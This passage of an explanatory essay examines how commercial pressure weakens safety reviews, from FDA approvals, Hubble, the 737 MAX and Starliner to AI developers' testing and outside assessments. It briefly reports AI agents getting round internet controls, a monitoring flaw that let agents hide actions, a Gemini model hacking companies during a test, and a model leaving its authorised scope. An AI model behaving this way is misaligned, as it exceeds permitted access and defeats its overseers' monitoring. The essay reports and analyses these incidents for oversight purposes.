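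Both estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

The FDA then challenged the data. Carpenter accepted that the study contained mistakes the agency had identified, but said the FDA's own records also had errors and the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, so the original odds ratios are best treated as superseded. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying two or three would noticeably change the result.

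In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may have reduced discussion at the end of the review.

Drugs approved just before a deadline might cause more trouble later even if nobody hurried. Reviewers can approve an obviously safe drug early, so the drugs still under review as the deadline approaches may be the difficult ones. The most informative comparison would be with drugs approved shortly after a deadline, because reviewers presumably had doubts about those too and took the time to resolve them.

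FDA reviews are only loosely comparable to AI reviews. FDA reviewers work for a public agency and receive trial results in a standard form, whereas most AI reviewers work for the developer whose launch they might delay. That difference probably makes AI reviews more vulnerable to pressure. But AI developers can postpone a launch without asking anyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Software projects that ran better under some pressure

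Budget and schedule pressure doesn't always make work worse. Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, studied projects at an international technology firm with $25 billion in annual revenue. They measured pressure by how far the agreed budget or schedule fell short of the team's own estimate.

Budget pressure had a U-shaped effect on project time and effort. Both fell as pressure rose from none to moderate, but more pressure beyond that increased them. One plausible reason is that a team with a generous budget tends to spend it, while a team with far too little takes shortcuts that it later has to repair.

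Nan and Harter expected the same pattern for schedule pressure but found no significant one. When they looked more closely at the projects, they suspected that clients' involvement had cancelled out any benefit. A team ready to work faster still has to wait if the client hasn't answered its questions.

These results provide little direct evidence about safety. Nan and Harter measured how long projects took and how much work they required, and controlled statistically for software quality. Pressure could therefore affect time and work as they found and still make reviewers miss more hazards. The data also come from one firm. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that b in the model is fixed. Modest pressure might lead reviewers to drop pointless meetings and find hazards faster, with only severe pressure making them skip tests.

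### Hubble's mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990, and within weeks astronomers found that it could not focus properly. Its main mirror, 2.4 metres across, was too flat at the edge by about two thousandths of a millimetre. A NASA board chaired by Lew Allen traced the source of the error and published its findings in *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990).

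The mirror's maker, Perkin-Elmer, had guided the polishing with an optical instrument called a null corrector. One lens in the instrument was 1.3 millimetres out of place, so the polishers shaped the mirror very precisely to the wrong curve.

Two other instruments had shown signs of the error, but Perkin-Elmer discounted both because it considered them less accurate than the null corrector. Nobody tested the finished telescope end to end, by sending light through both mirrors and looking at the image. A full test at the accuracy the telescope required would have been very expensive. But the error was so large that a much cruder test could have revealed it, as the readings from the other two instruments show.

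The Allen board called the reviews inside and outside the company inadequate. It concluded that competition, organisation, cost and schedule had helped to keep the full test results from people qualified to interpret them. The missing test was therefore not the only failure. Engineers who saw the three sets of readings side by side would have had to explain why the readings differed, and the comparison would have cost almost nothing.

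Hubble is strong evidence that pressure can eliminate a whole-system test and hide conflicting results from tests of a part. It is a weaker guide to how an AI review should look. A telescope mirror has one correct shape, and a single image taken on the ground would have shown whether Hubble's mirror had it. No single test can do this for the hospital assistant, so its testers have to decide how many scenarios are enough, and it is easier to cut that number a little at a time.

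### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a wrong reading of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The design allowed a single faulty sensor to activate MCAS, which the pilots knew little about.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined how the aircraft had gained approval. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Information about MCAS was spread across many documents, which made it difficult to judge whether the whole function complied with the rules.

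The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found a similar gap in Boeing's simulator tests. Boeing had asked pilots to respond to MCAS moving the tail when it shouldn't, but had not reproduced the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off, such as a shaking control column. The crews in the accidents faced several of these symptoms at once.

The evidence on pressure comes mainly from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), which describes strong pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, control costs and keep to the schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave the company a reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

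The committee also reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

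These official findings draw on company records, so they are much firmer than press reports. Linking them still takes some inference. The technical panel established that the assessment was fragmented, and the committee established that there was pressure, but neither could show that Boeing would have assessed MCAS as a whole given another year. The committee's majority staff also wrote its report during a political investigation. But the 2012 test makes it hard to blame a shortage of information, since Boeing had found the hazard six years before the first crash.

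### Starliner's crewed flight

Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams, on 5 June 2024, after the failed test of 2019 and a second uncrewed flight. As the capsule approached the International Space Station, five thrusters shut down and it briefly lost full control of its movement. The crew and flight controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. SpaceQ (2026) reported that seven of eight helium lines also leaked during the mission.

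NASA sent Boeing's Starliner capsule home empty in September. Its astronauts, Wilmore and Williams, had expected to spend eight to 10 days in space but stayed for 286, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026).

An independent team that NASA appointed in February 2025 finished its investigation that November, and NASA published the report on 19 February 2026. NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt. Administrator Jared Isaacman said that NASA had let its wish to have two companies that could carry crews influence engineering and operational decisions.

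The report describes most of the ways of weakening a review:

- NASA and Boeing accepted unexplained findings. Three thrusters in the service module had failed on the previous flight. Isaacman said that investigations of earlier problems often stopped before they reached the direct cause, applied a fix or accepted the problem as unexplained, as Aerospace America reported.
- Tests did not match the flight. The report blames Boeing's weak systems engineering and loose supervision of subcontractors for gaps in the hardware's qualification, the testing that shows a part can survive the conditions of a mission. It recommends tests that represent those conditions better.
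- An early design flaw survived almost to launch. The propulsion system was supposed to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit even after two failures, but it couldn't. The flaw dated from early development, and the team found it only during preparations for the crewed launch.
- People stopped raising doubts. One told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed."

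Isaacman also blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts, according to WLRN's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). The report adds that the launch seemed close for several years, which wore people out and limited the work they did to reduce risk. A date that keeps slipping can therefore do harm even though the project ends up with more time, because a team that always expects to launch in two months won't start a test that takes six.

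NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency, later blamed the problems with Boeing's Starliner capsule on overestimated readiness, unrealistic schedules and insufficient oversight, according to the Russian news report *В NASA связали проблемы корабля Boeing Starliner с просчётами в планировании* (Darth Sahara, 2026). In September 2026, Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reported that no astronauts will fly on Starliner before 2028.

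In February 2026 the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown, so it is not known whether a slower review would have found it. The flaw in the deorbit system is better evidence against the reviews, because checking the design against the requirement would have revealed it. Deadlines were only part of the pressure. NASA's contract gave it limited insight into Boeing's work, and the agency's wish for a second provider would have favoured approval even without a launch date.

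### From six months to days at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3. People involved said that tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with its competitors. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) also cites the Financial Times for the cut.

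The report also described two less visible ways to weaken a review. OpenAI had promised to test for dangerous uses by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on, for example, biological tasks to see how capable they could become. The newspaper said OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also ran some safety tests on checkpoints instead of the final version released to the public. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice.

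OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard required fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The reply could be right about time, because a shorter review can be a better one. In the model, if automation doubles b from 0.25 to 0.5 and a week's delay costs $5 million, the cheapest review falls from 9.2 weeks to 6 and misses one hazard instead of two. But if a review were cut from 26 weeks to one, testers would have to work 26 times as fast to find as many hazards. Automation might achieve that for a fixed set of questions, but it is much less likely to do so for unexpected hazards. The Financial Times quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only two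 months into testing.

A named official gave OpenAI's defence, but the testing times of six months and of days, and the claim about competitors, come from people the newspaper did not name. Those people may have seen only their own share of the tests, and the six months with GPT-4 may have included long periods when little happened. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, another model, supports part of the complaint about fine-tuning, since it gives a fine-tuning result on a biological task for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models.

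### What testers say about their time and access

When OpenAI released o3 later that month, METR said in *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (2025) that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time and only with simple harnesses. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores. This statement from a named tester supports the general complaint about haste, but it doesn't confirm a cut from six months.

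Some outside reviewers have since had more time. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR called its access unprecedented. It was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so the review isn't directly comparable to a safety test of one product.

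Competition can limit what a review reveals to the public, even when the reviewers have more access and plenty of time. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that important material was missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

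A developer can also run out of useful tests. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, most of the company's tests of how well models work on their own had become too easy to distinguish one strong model from another. Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. These staff are well informed and may be right, but they work for the company, and such a small group can easily share a blind spot.

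### Reviewing models that improve twice as fast

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the figure very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

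METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but called this share very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

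The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and performance on these may improve faster than a model's other abilities. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. But the estimate may be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't tell which while the most informative evidence is secret.

A METR review in August illustrates what this pace can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's public risk report that month understated the acceleration overall. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and judged that Anthropic had apparently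 already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These are judgements about a loosely defined threshold, and Anthropic's own analysis was still to come.

Developers also lose more ground by waiting when development is faster. WPXI reported that Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic's delay in training its next model would last at least six weeks, which he called substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors didn't mind, though share prices move for many reasons and the company had been listed for less than two weeks.

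If every developer works twice as fast, a lead of a given number of weeks represents twice as much progress. Suppose this doubles the cost of a week's delay in the model, from $5 million to $10 million. The cheapest review then shrinks from 9.2 weeks to 6.4 and misses four hazards instead of two. If AI also makes the reviewers twice as fast, the cheapest review takes 4.6 weeks and again misses two. But faster reviewers don't help with harms that develop slowly, such as when nurses gradually stop reading the assistant's reasons.

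## What makes a review hold against commercial pressure

A review can find a serious hazard and still change nothing. A hospital manager who wants to launch an AI system quickly can overrule the reviewers, choose more agreeable ones, give them only two days, take away half their staff or withhold their report. The usual protections are authority to stop the launch, independent reviewers, guaranteed time and access, money and staff set aside for the review, and publication of the report. AI developers tried versions of all of these in 2026, mostly on terms they had set themselves.

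### Authority to stop

The hospital could give its chief pharmacist the power to keep the assistant off the wards, and have her report to the medical director so that the manager in charge of the launch can't overrule her. She would need to be able to refuse approval at a gate and to switch the assistant off in the middle of the night without calling a meeting.

In an emergency, much depends on what staff must do when they aren't sure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made stopping the default. Help Net Security reports that when an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI announced this rule in August, but it evidently wasn't enough by itself, because in September the company took two and a half hours to stop the agent that got round its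 internet controls.

OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back models in 2026, despite the cost.

| Decision | What led to it | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face incident, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | The agent that got round the internet controls | Training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
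| OpenAI, late September | Internal tests and researchers' concerns | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model, from November to January at the earliest |

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of a review working as intended. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes it to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's two training pauses followed incidents, and Amodei presents Anthropic's delay as a voluntary step to meet a higher standard. None of these four cases is clearly a scheduled review that ended in refusal.

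These decisions show that a developer can stop under commercial pressure, but not how often developers do, because a company has more reason to announce a launch it postponed for safety than one it went ahead with against advice. In all four cases, the company that stopped the work could also decide when to restart it. The Russian magazine Profile reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale work, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it (*Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*).

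### A withdrawn pledge

A developer can also try to bind itself in advance. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for such an exception is that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones carry on and the public faces much the same risk.

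That is a serious argument, since one company's pause does nothing about another company's model. But the exception removes the protection when competition is closest, which is when the protection matters most. If the few months that usually separate leading US developers are not a significant lead, the exception would apply most times Anthropic might have to pause.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. A company can therefore hold back without a pledge, or abandon one it has made. A public pledge is still useful because outsiders notice when a company drops it and can ask why. But the frequent revision that Karnofsky recommends makes it harder for them to tell whether a company is correcting its pledge or backing away from it.

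### What 12 companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 AI companies' written plans for managing severe risks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

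The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, but combining the companies' best practices would give 75%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another. Several of the findings concern people who might challenge a launch:

- The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail.
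- Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit.
- Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which would include hazards like OpenAI's shared package store. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened later versions of their commitments without clearly justifying the change.

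The scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers did the study at SaferAI and scored companies against the framework by Campos and colleagues, several of whom also work there. A company that manages risk well in some other way could score badly. The study appeared in December 2025, about two months before Anthropic, which earned the top score, dropped its pledge to pause.

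### Independent reviewers

A chief pharmacist who can veto the launch still works for the hospital. An outside reviewer has less to lose if the launch is late, and may notice things the staff no longer see.

Some of the best evidence from AI comes from a pilot review at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions from monitoring. A test of the model alone would not have examined the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

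In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside the company for a time. The table compares two of these agreements with the summer pilot and with METR's work at Anthropic.

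| Assessment | Question | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Can agents evade the monitoring? | Three weeks | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary; the assessors could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed |
| METR at Anthropic | How much does AI speed up Anthropic's research? | About 11 weeks | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models; staff interviews | Anthropic could remove non-public information; METR could disclose that important material was missing |
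| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Four months, with six people | Agreed models, data and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may request cuts; no results on models used only inside the company |

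METR's new assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The newsletter thezvi says this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

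### The dispute over employee-level access

Transluce agrees with the critics on one point. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also objects to the limits on interviews, because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so some employees would probably say nothing. The Starliner investigators learned from interviews that people had stopped raising doubts, which test results are unlikely to show.

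Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired went further and said that the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed, since Altman had already promised employee-like access. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. They may have a grievance, but they worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident and know how such work goes. The newsletter adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

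OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says its rules balance access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. AI companies also fear that assessors could take secrets to a rival.

Fear of leaks is a good reason for supervised computers, background checks and confidentiality agreements. It is a weaker reason for letting the company choose which employees an assessor meets, because the assessor could be bound by the same secrecy rules as an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's control over the terms, though the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

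Assessors have little bargaining power while access is voluntary, because the developer can always offer less. For example, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued on 29 September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted much less and called the agreement an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Accepting was probably sensible, since refusing would have left Apollo with no new access.

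### Guaranteed time and access

A guarantee for AI reviewers would set a minimum time for a review, unlike the FDA's target dates, which set a maximum. In the stopping-time model, a developer that bears a fifth of the harm misses 10 hazards, and a rule requiring 9.2 weeks of review would cut that to two.

In practice, developers have decided how long outside assessors may stay. According to Mother Jones, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident initially had two days on site and got six because OpenAI invited them back twice. Apollo and Transluce now have agreed periods, so they can plan their work. But Transluce's published terms do not require any release to wait for its report, so a developer could launch before the assessment is finished.

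Reviewers' access matters as much as the time they have. Apollo argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also said that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use. Apollo has an interest in selling this kind of work, but the incident supports its argument, because six weeks with only the finished model would not have revealed the package store.

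A fixed minimum is hard to set because nobody knows the right length in advance. Nine weeks would be wasteful for a change to the hospital's approval screen and perhaps too short for a new kind of agent. Managers may also treat the minimum as the normal length and stop there, whatever the reviewers have found. The hospital could avoid some of this by also specifying the work a review must include, such as a full rehearsal with night staff before anyone may vote on the launch.

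### Money and staff

A guaranteed nine weeks of review is worth less if managers can take the reviewers away. Suppose a budget cut halves the review team and the rate at which it finds hazards, so b in the model falls from 0.25 to 0.125. After 9.2 weeks, the team has missed about six of the 20 hazards instead of two, even though the review lasted as long as the rule required. A separate budget that the launch manager can't reduce would prevent this.

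Anthropic says it used its delay to move people to safety work. Profile reports that dozens of specialists had moved to security projects in recent months and that more than 100 others were moving. Global News reports that the company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also building more isolated computing systems to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft.

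These figures come from Anthropic, and they measure effort better than safety. Eighteen thousand trivial issues could matter less than one open connection. The company can also move the staff back when the delay ends. Scripps News describes continuing Wall Street pressure since Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, and reports that delays to internal and commercial launches have already been costly. Temporary transfers are useful, but unlike a permanent budget, they may not last through the next launch.

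An outside reviewer who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid offending it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides workspace. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would require developers to hire an evaluator with no other financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would discourage developers from shopping for a lenient one, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. Public money or a levy on all developers would make reviewers even less dependent on the companies they review. A levy could still bring time pressure, though, as the FDA's fees came with target dates.

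### Publication

Publication makes it harder for managers to ignore a finding, because customers, journalists and regulators can ask what they did about it. Without outside attention, some findings come out late. KTVU reports that Google disclosed on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it.

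Embedded assessors can see more than outsiders but may publish less. OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood's summer pilot, while the public got a broad summary. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though a model can do serious harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

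Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how to evade a monitor would help attackers, and employees may speak more freely if their words stay private. But the developer usually decides what is too sensitive to disclose, and embarrassing evidence is often also confidential.

The newer agreements partly deal with restrictions on assessors by letting the assessors describe them. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement. Readers can use these disclosures to decide whether to give a conclusion less weight, but they still can't check the conclusion itself.

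Transluce's complete findings will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disagreements over access or cuts to the committee. If a hazard is too dangerous to publish, this may be more useful than a public summary, because the committee oversees the company's safety process. But the public will still have to trust the committee to act.

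### Giving outsiders legal power

Every protection so far depends on the developer's consent, including those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but the accord has no legal force. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro.

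Existing laws mostly require developers to disclose information. Amodei explained in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported transparency laws because detailed rules written too early could impose pointless work and miss the real risks. He listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also requires audits. An audit requirement ensures an outside review even when the company would rather refuse one. But an audit doesn't stop a release unless someone with the power to block it acts on the findings.

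Fines also have limited force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. In the stopping-time model, where a week's delay costs $5 million, the maximum fine for one violation equals less than a day and a half of delay. A large damages award would have more effect because it would raise the share of the harm that the developer pays for. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit follows the event and can't undo irreversible harm.

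In June, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, Axios reported. In November he extended the proposal to training, so that the government could block a model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. WPXI reports that he also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Risk assessments would cover models that developers use internally.

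This would give a review the authority that voluntary assessments lack and bind every US developer, which would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. But reviewers would still face pressure. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, yet deadlines appear to have affected its reviews. Also, because Amodei's thresholds concern a model's capabilities, officials would need broader powers to examine the ward, the data feed or the nurse.

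### Incumbents, discretion and rivals abroad

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules its competitors can't afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replied that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe the danger is real. He may be right, but the rules they propose could still favour Anthropic.

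The cost of complying would fall hardest on a new company trying to build a frontier model, because it would need lawyers and evaluators before it had much revenue. Small firms that use other people's models would escape most of the burden if the law applied only to the most capable models. David Sacks later complained about the plan, comparing it to the US offices that license drivers and vehicles. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Kahn (2026) points out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true of aviation and medicine, though both are expensive for newcomers to enter.

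Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries more about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. An official with a veto could use it to punish a company for its politics or reward a friend. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. But without a government veto, the discretion stays with executives whose own frameworks often don't make clear who has the final say, as Stelling and colleagues found.

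Rivals abroad are harder to deal with because US law can't make them wait. Amodei accepts that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and puts the US lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. Gould and Bostock calculated a 126-day delay for a 60-day wait. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, that delay would use up about 70% of a six-month lead or 35% of a 12-month one.

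The size of the lead and the length of the delay are both rough estimates, and an international agreement could change the calculation. The lead also depends on keeping models secure. A rival that stole a finished model's weights could catch up almost at once, so a delay used to secure the weights might preserve more of the lead than it uses up.
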